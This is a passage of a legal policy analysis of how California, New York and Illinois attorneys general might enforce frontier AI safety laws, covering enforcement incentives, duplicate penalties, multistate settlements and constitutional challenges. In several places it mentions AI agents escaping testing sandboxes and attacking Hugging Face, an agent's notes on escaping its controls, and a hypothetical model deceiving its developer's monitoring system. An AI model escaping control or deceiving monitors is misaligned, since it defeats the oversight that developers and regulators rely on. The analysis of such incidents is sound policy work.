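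These motives can be hard to tell apart from outside, because an office seldom explains why it did not sue. Suppose two developers each fail to send Cal OES a quarterly summary, and the attorney general penalizes only the one whose chief executive funded a rival candidate. That looks like retaliation, but the other developer may have reported its own mistake. The donation alone proves little, since companies often give to whichever candidate they expect to win. Written criteria that the office adopted before either case arose would be much better evidence. So would an internal memo, especially one showing that staff recommended both cases and the attorney general dropped one without giving a reason.

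Comparing similar cases is difficult when the law covers so few companies. OpenAI complains that California singled it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. That complaint would be fair if Attorney General Rob Bonta ignored equally serious incidents at OpenAI's rivals. But Cheng (2026) reports in *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic* that he was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic in September. He can also defend starting with OpenAI by pointing to the scale of the attack on Hugging Face. How he treats the other developers will show more about his motives than his choice of first defendant.

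### What researchers have found

Most research on attorneys general concerns lawsuits against the federal government or joint cases against whole industries. In *Federalism on Trial* (2015), Paul Nolette traced how attorneys general came to influence national policy, partly through a history of their cases against drug companies. He found that they traditionally represented their states but increasingly claimed to represent individuals' interests as well. In *State Public-Law Litigation in an Age of Polarization* (2018), Lemos and Young draw on his account to argue that large settlements can work like national regulation. The tobacco settlement of the 1990s, for example, strengthened warning labels and restricted advertising across the country. An attorney general who wanted to shape national policy would gain more from a case that changed how developers test models than from one that penalized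 a late form.

Lemos and Young also examined money and party, using a database of campaign contributions to candidates for attorney general from 1990 to 2012. The records before 2000 were patchy. Seven candidates each raised more than $1 million in 2012, led by Greg Abbott of Texas with $13.9 million. The Republican Attorneys General Association, which helps elect Republicans to the office, raised $470,000 in 2002 and $16 million in 2014.

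The same database estimates each politician's ideology from the pattern of who donates to whom. Among attorneys general elected from 2000 to 2012, the most conservative Democrat was to the left of the most liberal Republican. Lemos and Young conclude that the two parties' attorneys general increasingly pursue different causes or take opposite sides in the same case. The ideology scores are based on donations, though, not on decisions about whom to sue. Attorneys general also sometimes sue administrations of their own party. Farnsworth and Linford counted 13 multistate suits that Democratic attorneys general brought without Republicans against the Obama administration, and eight against the Biden administration.

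Party is a weaker predictor of which attorneys general will sue when the defendant is a technology company. Republicans have brought most of the state lawsuits against OpenAI, even though Republican attorneys general founded their association in 1999 partly to stop what they called "government lawsuit abuse" and business groups spent heavily to elect more of them.

The prospect of a large payment can also influence which cases an office brings, even if the office keeps none of the money. Lemos and Minzner (2014), in *For-Profit Public Enforcement*, argue that public enforcers seek large payments partly because some agencies keep a share and partly because a record sum is easy to publicize. Massachusetts's attorney general reported more than $400 million in recoveries and savings in one year on a budget of $37 million, and called it a return of about ten to one. Lemos and Minzner predict that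 enforcers with these incentives will bring more cases but focus less on court orders that change a company's conduct. Their evidence that the incentives exist is stronger than their evidence of how much they change decisions.

Both incentives are present in California and New York. Each office puts dollar totals in the titles of its announcements, and UCL penalties help replenish a fund that pays for California's consumer cases. SB 53's penalty clause does not mention such a fund, and a $1 million penalty would be tiny beside Meta's settlement with the states, which could cost the company up to $18 billion. Money therefore gives Bonta a reason to prefer the UCL, but it does not fully explain his suit against OpenAI, in which he emphasizes court-ordered changes to the company's testing. The state has also borrowed heavily from the fund, so his office cannot count on spending what it wins.

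Other scholars whom Lemos and Minzner cite expect public lawyers to choose easy cases, or to be lenient with industries where they hope to work. One describes federal securities regulation as a cycle of "neglect and hysterical overreaction". If that pattern holds for AI, attorneys general will ignore missing summaries for years and then act quickly after a frightening accident.

Lobbyists have influenced some decisions too. In 2014, Eric Lipton of *The New York Times* used thousands of emails, obtained through public-records requests, to show how companies' lobbyists courted attorneys general through donations and corporate-sponsored conferences. Some attorneys general then dropped inquiries or took a softer position. Such emails are stronger evidence than donation totals because they can connect a lobbyist's request to a decision.

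### Bonta and James after the 2026 election

Both attorneys general won re-election easily on 3 November. Bonta led the Republican Michael Gates by 63.6% to 36.4% in early returns (Daily Bruin, *Rob Bonta wins another term as California attorney general*, 2026). Letitia James won a third term against Saritha Komatireddy, a former federal prosecutor (WAMC, *New York Attorney General James wins reelection to third term*, 2026), with more than 65% of the vote in unofficial returns (*Hochul, DiNapoli and James head toward comfortable victories in New York*, 2026).

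California limits its attorney general to two terms, so Bonta cannot run for the office again, though he could run for a different one. James faces no term limit. Given their wide electoral margins, neither has much reason to fear losing votes over a developer's late incident report.

Bonta sued OpenAI 13 days after the election, and James announced her AI unit a day later. If they had mainly wanted votes, they probably would have acted sooner. Bonta had also announced his subpoena by 1 October, which suggests he wasn't waiting to avoid a fight with a rich industry during the campaign. Eight other states sued OpenAI 20 days before the election, and six of them were electing an attorney general that year. The election may have influenced their timing, but the Meta settlement in August had also just given them a model to copy.

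The attorneys general of California and New York have stated broad priorities. Bonta called scrutiny of OpenAI and Anthropic "a top priority for our office", according to Cheng. James's campaign site, Letitia James for New York, lists lower costs for working families, accountability for "bad actors", and New Yorkers' rights and safety. It also cites more than 50 lawsuits against the Trump administration.

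Lawsuits against the federal government compete with AI enforcement for senior lawyers' time. States jointly sued the federal government nearly 100 times between January 2025 and May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue States Take Up Texas Federal Suit Tactic* (2026). Newsday's *Letitia A. James for New York State attorney general* (2026) reports that Democratic attorneys general from 22 states hold a video call at least once a week. In Cronkite News (2025), an Oregon official says the test for such suits is whether Oregonians are being harmed and whether someone is violating the law. A missing AI safety summary would not meet the first condition, because it harms nobody directly.

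California and New York require candidates to disclose their donors, so anyone can check whether AI companies or their executives gave to Bonta or James. A gift would matter most if a case against the donor then stalled without explanation. The industry has already influenced SB 53, according to Winshell (2025) in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, which reports that legislators weakened the bill after technology companies lobbied them.

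### What attorneys general have chosen so far

The table lists the main state actions on AI and children's online safety since September 2025.

| Date | Action | Attorneys general | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Letter to OpenAI's board | 2 | Deaths of young users |
| June 2026 | Florida's suit over ChatGPT | 1 | Harm to users, especially children |
| By October 2026 | Joint investigation of OpenAI, led by New York | 42 | Product safety and privacy |
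| August 2026 | Letter to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack | 15 | Escaped agents |
| 14 October 2026 | Separate suits over ChatGPT | 8 | Harm to users, especially children |
| 4 November 2026 | Support for the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act | 45 | Children online |
| 16 November 2026 | California's suit over the Hugging Face attack | 1 | Escaped agents |
| 24 November 2026 | Objection to the sale of Character.AI's chats | 42 | Privacy, especially children's |

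Coalitions of 42 to 45 attorneys general formed over children's safety and privacy, while no more than 15 acted together over escaped agents. Joining a coalition takes far fewer resources than suing, so these numbers measure agreement better than effort. In the 2025 letter, Bonta and Delaware's Kathy Jennings called the deaths of young ChatGPT users "unacceptable", according to MLex. In *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office objected to the chatbot company's plan to auction private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, about a tenth of them registered to minors. The same office backed the federal bill in *Attorney General Bonta Reaffirms Support for Federal Legislation to Protect Kids Online* (2026).

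New York's investigation of OpenAI has a similar emphasis. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a report on a subpoena that a state coalition, apparently the same one, served in June. The subpoena covered advertising, health data, minors, older people and chatbots that flatter their users, among other subjects. It also covered deep-learning models, but the reported list does not mention catastrophic risk or safety frameworks.

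The eight October suits came from Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. The states share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that suing separately lets each state put its case to a local jury. The states mainly allege that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence or suicide.

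Attorneys general had a profitable example to follow in a New Mexico case against Meta. In August, a judge added $567 million to the jury's $375 million penalty, bringing the total to $942 million, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a Platformer article.

The suits also cover more than harm to children. Arizona alleges that OpenAI deceived consumers by failing to secure its testing sandboxes and hiding the resulting hacks, according to Zweifel-Keegan. Iowa has a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. The states also want courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values, the Platformer article reports. These attorneys general used a familiar kind of case, harm to children, to raise dangers that SB 53 was meant to address.

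None of the nine states that have sued over ChatGPT could have sued under SB 53, because only California's attorney general can. Their suits show what worries attorneys general, but not whether one with the power to enforce a frontier AI law would neglect it. Bonta's suit over the Hugging Face attack is better evidence, because it shows that he will act on a frontier danger even when no child has been injured. But that attack had a named victim and worldwide publicity, so the suit is weaker evidence that he would pursue an unpublicized failure to file a report.

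### Suing a home-state industry

Most of the companies that SB 53 covers have their headquarters in California, which could make its attorney general either tougher or more lenient.

Bonta can reach witnesses and documents more easily than most attorneys general, and safety employees who want to report a danger live nearby. He also supervises the charity that controls OpenAI. Californians may expect him to take responsibility for companies that their state's laws and universities helped build.

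On the other hand, those companies employ many Californians, pay taxes and can threaten to expand elsewhere. Their executives could become donors, and their legal departments could hire the office's staff. An attorney general in Iowa can demand a halt to OpenAI's research without risking many local jobs. Lemos and Young similarly note that Washington State may resent it if New York pursues Microsoft aggressively.

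Bonta's suit suggests that local ties do not protect a developer after a serious public incident. They could still matter in a minor case, where no one would notice if the attorney general did not act. James has less at stake if a San Francisco company slows its research, but the technology industry employs many New Yorkers too.

### Checks on an attorney general who does nothing

The whistleblower figures due from 2027 will be more useful for spotting inaction than Cal OES's yearly figures on incident reports. A developer that reports an incident on time has obeyed the law, so 20 incident reports and no lawsuits could mean that everyone complied. It would be more worrying if the same number of whistleblower complaints led to no lawsuits, though some complaints will be mistaken.

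Legislators can ask the attorney general's staff about those figures at budget hearings, add staff positions, or let other officials sue. A legislative hearing put Cal OES's view of the Hugging Face attack on record. In New York, legislators could ask how many incident reports the DFS office forwarded to James and what happened to each.

Journalists and watchdog groups can compare published frameworks with system cards, as the Midas Project did for GPT-5.3-Codex. They can make it embarrassing for an attorney general to ignore a public breach, but they cannot report a developer's failure to send a confidential summary unless an employee tells them about it. Other states can act under their own consumer laws, as Arizona and Iowa have over the testing of agents, but they cannot collect SB 53's penalties and would have little basis to sue over a missing California filing.

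Bonta and James could make it easier to judge how they use their discretion by publishing how many possible violations their offices reviewed each year and why they closed those that did not lead to a case. The reasons could be as brief as "no violation found" or "corrected before harm occurred", which would not identify a company. The public could also see if an office had reviewed nothing that year.

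## When California and New York pursue the same developer

From 1 January 2027, a large developer that breaks its safety framework will usually break the law in two states at once. It publishes one framework, and California and New York both require it to follow that document. It also releases each model nationwide with a single system card, so a false claim in the card can violate both acts. Each attorney general can sue over the same conduct without waiting for the other. (The RAISE Act doesn't reach back to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so New York could pursue OpenAI over that only under older laws.)

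### Where each law reaches

New York's territorial limit depends on where the model is, not where the misconduct happened. If a developer skips a promised test at its San Francisco laboratory and then sells the model to New Yorkers, New York can penalize the skipped test.

Unreleased models are harder for New York to reach. A research model that Californian staff build and run only on servers in Texas seems to fall outside the RAISE Act. If the model's agents broke into a computer in Manhattan, New York's attorney general could argue that the model was "operating" in the state, but no court has considered that argument. SB 53 doesn't require California to prove that link. The two laws overlap almost completely for commercial models and less for internal ones.

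A developer can't defend itself in one state by showing that it obeyed the other's law. Both acts make their duties "cumulative" with duties under "other law", a phrase broad enough to include another state's statute. Both let officials accept incident reports that meet an equivalent federal standard, but neither allows a report to another state as a substitute.

If both states approved the same federal standard, a developer that chose to follow it would have only one deadline. That deadline would probably have to be close to 72 hours, because the text published by the New York State Senate allows only federal rules "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" New York's own. But missing the federal standard would violate both state acts, so one late federal report could lead to two state penalties.

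### One incident, two deadlines

Suppose that in March 2027 a developer's engineers learn from logs that a model sold in both states has deceived the company's monitoring system in a way that counts as a critical safety incident. Ten days later, the developer sends the same report to Cal OES and New York's DFS office.

| Day | Event | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Engineers find the logs | The 15 days start, if finding the logs counts as "discovering" the incident | The 72 hours start, if the logs support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
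| 3 | Investigation continues | No report due | Deadline |
| 6 | Investigators conclude that the event qualifies | The 15 days start, on the developer's reading | Deadline already missed |
| 10 | Developer reports | On time | Seven days late |
| 15 | None | Deadline if the count began on day 0 | |
| 21 | None | Deadline if the count began on day 6 | |

The report is on time in California on either reading. New York's case depends on what the engineers knew in the first week. If the logs were ambiguous and the engineers had no good reason to suspect an incident until day 8, New York's deadline would be day 11, and the report would be on time there too.

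The developer could have avoided the problem by sending both states a short report within 72 hours and adding details later, since both acts allow amended reports. If it had waited until day 25, it would have missed both deadlines and could have owed each state up to $1 million for a first violation.

### Paying twice

The constitutional ban on double jeopardy is unlikely to help the developer. In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the ban applies only to repeated criminal punishment, and civil penalties ordinarily aren't criminal punishment. Even in criminal cases, two states can punish the same act. In *Heath v. Alabama* (1985), a man who had arranged his wife's murder pleaded guilty in Georgia and received a life sentence. Alabama then convicted him of the same killing and sentenced him to death. The court allowed this because each state was enforcing its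 own law.

Neither AI act lets a developer deduct a payment to one state from a penalty owed to the other. The developer could ask the second judge for a smaller penalty because of the earlier payment, but both acts require judges to consider severity, and paying California doesn't make a late report to New York less severe.

A settlement with California leaves New York's claims intact, because Attorney General Rob Bonta cannot release claims that belong to another state. A developer that wants to settle both states' claims needs an agreement with each attorney general.

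Going to trial carries a different risk, which is that losing in one state could hurt the developer in the other. If California proves that the developer broke its framework, New York can ask its own court to treat that finding as settled, since the developer has already had a full opportunity to contest it. If California loses, New York can still bring its own case because it wasn't a party to the first one, so the developer would have to win again. A settlement without an admission of fault avoids the risk of a loss carrying over, which gives the first state to sue some extra bargaining power.

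A finding in California would help New York only on an issue that the two laws share. A ruling that a framework satisfies California's looser wording wouldn't decide whether it describes the same topics "in detail", as New York requires. A violation in California also shouldn't trigger New York's $3 million ceiling for later violations, because New York's penalty clause refers to failures under its own act.

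### How states work together

Attorneys general who suspect the same company often investigate as a group. One or two lead states write the subpoenas and negotiate, and the offices agree to keep shared evidence confidential. If the company settles, each state usually files its own version of the agreement in its own courts.

New York served the subpoena on OpenAI in a multistate investigation of ChatGPT, according to HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026).

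States can also benefit from one another's demands without coordinating. Stan (2026) reported in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* that the 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August told it to keep notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls. If OpenAI complies, the notes will still exist when California or New York asks for them.

Under the AI laws, New York can share developers' reports more easily than California can. New York's DFS office can send them to "other governmental entities", which could include Bonta's office. Cal OES can share incident reports with "appropriate state agencies", which probably means California's own agencies, so it may be unable to send them to New York. Bonta has more freedom with evidence he obtains by subpoena, because California's general investigation statute lets him share it with prosecutors in other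 states who agree to keep it confidential.

The Google location-tracking case shows how long a joint investigation can take. In August 2018 the Associated Press reported that Google stored people's movements even after they turned off the Location History setting. Oregon and Nebraska led the investigation that followed, and 40 states, including New York, settled with Google for $391.5 million in November 2022, 51 months after the report. Oregon's attorney general announced that the state would receive about $14.8 million, roughly 50% more than an equal share.

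California stayed out of that settlement and reached its own ten months later, for $93 million. That was about $2.40 per resident, compared with about $1.70 across the 40 states. The difference shows why a large state might prefer to act alone, though one case doesn't prove that doing so pays better.

A joint case under the AI laws could move faster because far fewer states would have to agree. Other attorneys general could join only by bringing claims under their own states' consumer laws.

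### How the two cases could diverge

California has more reason to sue early because its one-year limit on suing for penalties probably applies to SB 53, while New York generally allows three years to sue for a penalty created by statute. New York Attorney General Letitia James could therefore wait, study the evidence that emerges in California, and use any findings against the developer.

New York's attorney general might want to file first if she thought California's case was weak. The acts' wording is so similar that the first ruling on a phrase such as "materially increased catastrophic risk" would influence judges in both states. An early defeat in one state could make the other's cases harder to win.

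California and New York could impose conflicting requirements on testing, though these would probably come from general law or settlements, because the penalty clauses in both AI acts authorize only monetary penalties. Suppose the judge in Bonta's lawsuit bars OpenAI from testing models with their safety filters off until an outside expert approves the sandbox, and a New York settlement requires tests with the filters off before every release. OpenAI could obey both by postponing the release.

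A worse conflict would arise if one state ordered a developer to delete personal data that its agents had stolen and the other ordered it to keep complete logs containing that data. The states could reduce this risk by choosing the same outside auditor, or by letting the developer return to court if the orders conflict.

The most likely problem is a low first settlement. If California settled for $100,000 over a report filed on day 25, the developer would offer New York the same amount. James could refuse, but she would have to explain to a judge why an identical delay deserved a much larger penalty.

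A state that settles first can protect itself with a clause entitling it to any better terms the company later gives another state. Mississippi, Florida and Texas had such clauses in their tobacco settlements and collected more money after Minnesota negotiated better terms in 1998. If California settled first with an AI developer, such a clause would also make the developer more reluctant to offer New York a better deal.

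### Illinois as a third enforcer

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a third frontier AI law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Act copies most of the duties in the California and New York laws. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit requirements begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

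Only the Illinois attorney general can sue for the main penalties, which are capped, as in New York, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The money goes to an attorney general's fund. If recoveries influence which cases an office brings, as Lemos and Minzner argue, Illinois has an incentive to sue that the California and New York acts do not expressly provide.

Illinois also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when they learn enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The day-10 report would be late in Illinois as well as New York. Unlike the other two laws, the Illinois act requires developers to report directly to the attorney general as well as to an emergency agency. A developer that reported an incident late in all three states could face up to $3 million in penalties if each state treated it as a first violation, or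 $7 million if New York and Illinois both applied their higher maximum.

The annual independent audit may be the Illinois act's most useful feature for California and New York. The auditor must describe any "material deviations" from the act's requirements, including the developer's duty to follow its framework. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. If a company uses one framework everywhere, Bonta and James could read an expert's account of where it fell short without hiring one. They would still have to prove the violation, and the redactions could hide details they need.

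Illinois is also stricter about which federal standards can replace its own requirements. A developer can satisfy the whole Illinois act by meeting an approved federal standard, but only if that standard requires comparable independent audits. A federal reporting rule that California and New York both accepted might therefore not qualify in Illinois. More states may follow, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that were pending in June 2026.

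### The argument over duplication

Businesses' advisers object that each new law adds work without making anyone much safer. Wiley's lawyers, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, call New York's act "another unique state standard" despite its similarity to California's, and cite the different reporting deadlines. Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois law as part of an "emerging patchwork". Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, an essay for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that proposals like California's and New York's would impose costs outside those states that far outweigh the local benefits. They wrote before New York dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut its penalties, so part of their objection is out of date.

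The states' supporters reply that legislators aligned the laws on purpose. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, says the laws appear to be an "intentionally coordinated set" and expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as global companies did with Europe's data-protection law. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that Pritzker presented the Illinois act as a response to federal inaction, saying that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation". OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reports.

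The supporters are right about most of the compliance work. A company can write one detailed framework and adopt a 72-hour deadline for every state. It would still have to send about 12 internal-use summaries a year, four to each state, but it could send the same ones to every state. That is a small burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

Making the states' laws more alike doesn't resolve the objection to repeated penalties, because the more closely the laws match, the more often one mistake violates all of them. Legislators could fix this by crediting penalties paid to other states, and could reduce paperwork by accepting reports filed with them.

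The industry's argument omits a benefit of overlapping enforcement. If Bonta decides not to act when a developer violates its own framework, James can still seek a penalty for the same breach, provided the model is available in New York.

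## Federal and constitutional objections

A developer sued for penalties could argue that SB 53 or the RAISE Act is unenforceable because it forces companies to speak, burdens trade between states, or conflicts with federal policy. These arguments could defeat a case even if the attorney general proved every violation. They are separate from the constitutional limits on subpoenas and excessive fines.

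A developer can raise these objections before the attorney general sues for penalties. xAI sued California in federal court over a different AI law before the state had tried to enforce it. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that the judge let xAI sue because it had complied only partly and the attorney general would not rule out enforcement. A developer with a thin SB 53 framework could try the same approach.

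If the attorney general files first in state court, the case will normally stay there, because a federal defense alone does not move a case to federal court. Federal judges also usually decline to interfere with a state enforcement case that has already begun. On these questions, California judges must follow the U.S. Supreme Court but not the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Both sides may therefore have a reason to file first.

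### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A developer's argument would run like this:

1. The acts make a developer publish statements it might prefer not to make.
2. Those statements are opinions about future dangers, not facts about a product.
3. A law that compels opinions must pass strict scrutiny, which means it must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it.
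4. The state could have protected the public while compelling less speech.

The state would accept that the acts compel speech and dispute the rest. Courts are more lenient when a law compels commercial speech, which includes advertising and some other information about what a company sells. Under intermediate scrutiny, the test from *Central Hudson* (1980), the state must show that its rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. *Zauderer* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertisements, is more lenient still and lets a state require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial information" if the rule reasonably serves a legitimate purpose and does not burden the speaker too heavily.

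California lost a similar case over AB 587, which made large social media platforms report to the attorney general on their content-moderation policies. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* quotes the list of required subjects, which included how a platform defined and addressed hate speech, extremism, disinformation and foreign political interference. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a Ninth Circuit panel reversed a lower court's refusal to block the reports, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith.

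The Ninth Circuit panel thought that a platform explaining what it counts as hate speech is taking a position on a disputed subject. *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, summarizes the panel's reasoning that writing this position into a company policy does not turn it into commercial speech. The panel therefore applied strict scrutiny, and AB 587 failed. California could have asked platforms whether they moderated certain categories without making them define those categories.

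A year later the Ninth Circuit ruled for Oregon in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). When drug manufacturers raise the price of certain drugs by 10% or more in a year, Oregon makes them report their costs, revenue and profits to a state agency, along with a narrative explanation of the increase. Judge Lucy Koh's majority opinion treated all of these disclosures as commercial speech and upheld the requirement under intermediate scrutiny. Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part, reasoning that making a company explain its pricing strategy went beyond commercial speech.

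*Stolfi* is useful to an attorney general enforcing incident-reporting duties, because incident reports go to the state and describe something that has already happened. Part of the Appeal's *What you don't know can hurt you* reads the decision to mean that reports to a government face strict scrutiny only if they require a political or ideological statement. The drug makers have asked the U.S. Supreme Court to take the case, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. On 22 June 2026 the justices invited the federal government's views. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, calls this a relatively rare sign of interest. A ruling against Oregon would weaken the best precedent for SB 53's reporting duties.

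### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The most important pending case for AI disclosure concerns AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish a summary of the data used to train their generative AI systems. The law lists 12 topics for the summary, such as where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted work, and when the developer collected it. xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued Attorney General Rob Bonta on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without compensation, and was too vague.

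Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training disclosure law on 4 March 2026. In the extracts published as The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he reasoned that the summaries are probably commercial speech because they help people decide which AI model to use. A customer might want to know, for instance, whether a model had trained on certain medical data. He applied *Central Hudson*, noting that the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertisements.

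Bernal found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its free-speech claim, but not the likelihood of success it needed for an immediate order. Evidence might still show that the summaries do little for consumers or that the law requires more than it needs to. He also wanted more evidence before deciding the vagueness claim.

xAI appealed, and its brief called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. On 18 November it asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the decision. The court had published no ruling by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports.

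A broad ruling in this case could affect SB 53 and the RAISE Act, although neither law is part of it. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would endanger nearly any disclosure law, while California wants a more lenient test than the one Bernal used. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for a group supporting California, told Transformer that the courts would probably side with the state. He warned that repeated requests for temporary orders could make AI laws go in and out of effect unpredictably.

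### Whether a safety framework is fact or opinion

The Ninth Circuit's newest guidance is its ruling on two climate laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. On 9 November 2026, a divided panel let California keep requiring large companies to report greenhouse-gas emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The panel wrote that these figures "function like product warnings in capital markets", according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). It ruled against requiring companies to report emissions by their suppliers and customers, because those figures describe other people's conduct.

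They also ruled against a second law, which required reports on climate-related financial risk. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court objected to making companies predict legislation, litigation and damage to their reputation, and judge how climate change should influence their strategy. All of these rulings are preliminary, and none concerns AI.

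A frontier AI framework contains both kinds of material. The table applies the court's reasoning to each main duty.

| Duty | What the developer has to disclose | Closest comparison | Risk of losing on speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Release date, intended uses, results of completed tests | A company's own emissions | Low |
| Incident report | What happened and when | Oregon's drug-price reports | Low |
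| Framework: procedures | Which tests staff run and who approves a release | Between emissions data and moderation policies | Moderate |
| Framework: risk judgments | When a capability becomes dangerous and what to do about it | Climate-risk reports | Highest |

A company's statement that its staff test whether each model can help with biological weapons is a checkable fact about its operations, but a statement that a model becomes dangerous at a certain score is a judgment on which experts disagree. The summaries of internal-use risks also contain predictions and often concern models that nobody can buy, so they are harder to defend as consumer information. However, companies submit them confidentially to the state, which makes them more like Oregon's reports.

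The state has a good reply even on risk judgments. The law in *X Corp.* required each platform to define contested terms such as "hate speech", whereas SB 53 itself defines "catastrophic risk". A developer that considers its model harmless can say so if it explains how it reached that conclusion. Whether a chatbot can help someone make a nerve agent is also a technical question, even if AI policy is political.

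A framework looks more like a factual disclosure than a climate-risk report does, because most of it describes what a company does with its own product. New York's version is more exposed to challenge than California's because its demand for detail compels developers to explain more of their reasoning. However, Ninth Circuit decisions do not bind courts in New York, and the Second Circuit has applied the lenient *Zauderer* test to labels on mercury lamps and calorie counts on menus, neither of which involved deceptive advertising.

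If a court applied strict scrutiny, the developer would have to suggest a less restrictive alternative. In the climate case, the judges suggested that California could regulate emissions directly. The equivalent here would be mandatory safety standards, which most developers would like much less than publishing a framework.

Evidence that disclosure works could matter more than classification. In the climate case, the judges credited studies that found mandatory reporting reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%. No comparable figure exists for AI frameworks because the laws are so new. Bonta could offer the Hugging Face attack as evidence of the danger, but he would still need to show that disclosure helps reduce it.

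An attorney general worried about this objection could first bring a case over an unreported incident or a broken testing promise. A penalty for skipping a promised test punishes the company's conduct, though the developer would answer that the state had forced it to make the promise. If a court blocked the framework duty, it would also have to decide whether the rest of SB 53 could remain in force without it. The climate case has now gone back to a trial judge on a similar question.

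General consumer law avoids most of the problem, because a UCL claim over a false safety announcement concerns something the company chose to say, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. Some statements would still be disputed, such as an executive's essay on whether AI will destroy humanity. Such an essay is closer to political debate than to advertising, so SB 53's ban on false statements is more vulnerable when applied to it than to a company's description of a product's test results.

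### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts infer from this that states may not unduly burden that trade. A developer would argue that it trains one model and releases it everywhere, so it cannot keep a separate framework for California, and California's rules therefore govern its work in every state. It would add that this burden outweighs any benefit to Californians. Perault and Ramaswamy made a similar argument before New York softened its act.

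*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes that argument difficult. California bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very cramped conditions, wherever the farm is, and nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. Producers objected that the ban forced farmers elsewhere to rebuild their barns. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it has large practical effects outside the state. The main constitutional concern is discrimination in favor of local businesses over out-of-state ones.

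SB 53 does not favor local businesses. It applies the same rules to every large frontier developer, and most of them are based in California. It also requires less than the pork law, which made farmers change how their pigs lived. Under SB 53, a developer can train the same model as before and publish documents about it.

The developer could still invoke an older test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law that treats everyone equally fails if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The pork producers lost on this argument too, but the justices disagreed about why, and six of the nine thought courts could still use the test in such cases. The developer would argue that nobody has shown that quarterly summaries prevent disasters. The state would answer that the paperwork costs a large developer little compared with the disasters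 in question, and the state should usually win.

A state's position is weakest when the conduct has almost no connection with the state, as when a company builds a model in Texas, runs it only there, and has no Californian staff or customers. SB 53 has no territorial clause to exclude this model, but California's courts generally presume that the state's laws do not cover conduct entirely outside it. California's attorney general can avoid the dispute by choosing a model that Californians use or that a company developed in California. New York's attorney general has more reason to be careful about internal models. A consumer claim over statements made to New Yorkers about such a model would have a much clearer local connection.

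### Acts of Congress and executive orders

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law preempts, or overrides, conflicting state law. Congress can expressly forbid states to regulate a subject. Courts can also find preemption when Congress has left no room for state rules, when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

In each case, a developer must identify a federal law, such as a statute or a regulation authorized by statute. A federal law that conflicts with SB 53 or the RAISE Act is hard to find. No general federal statute prohibits AI companies from publishing safety frameworks or reporting incidents to a state.

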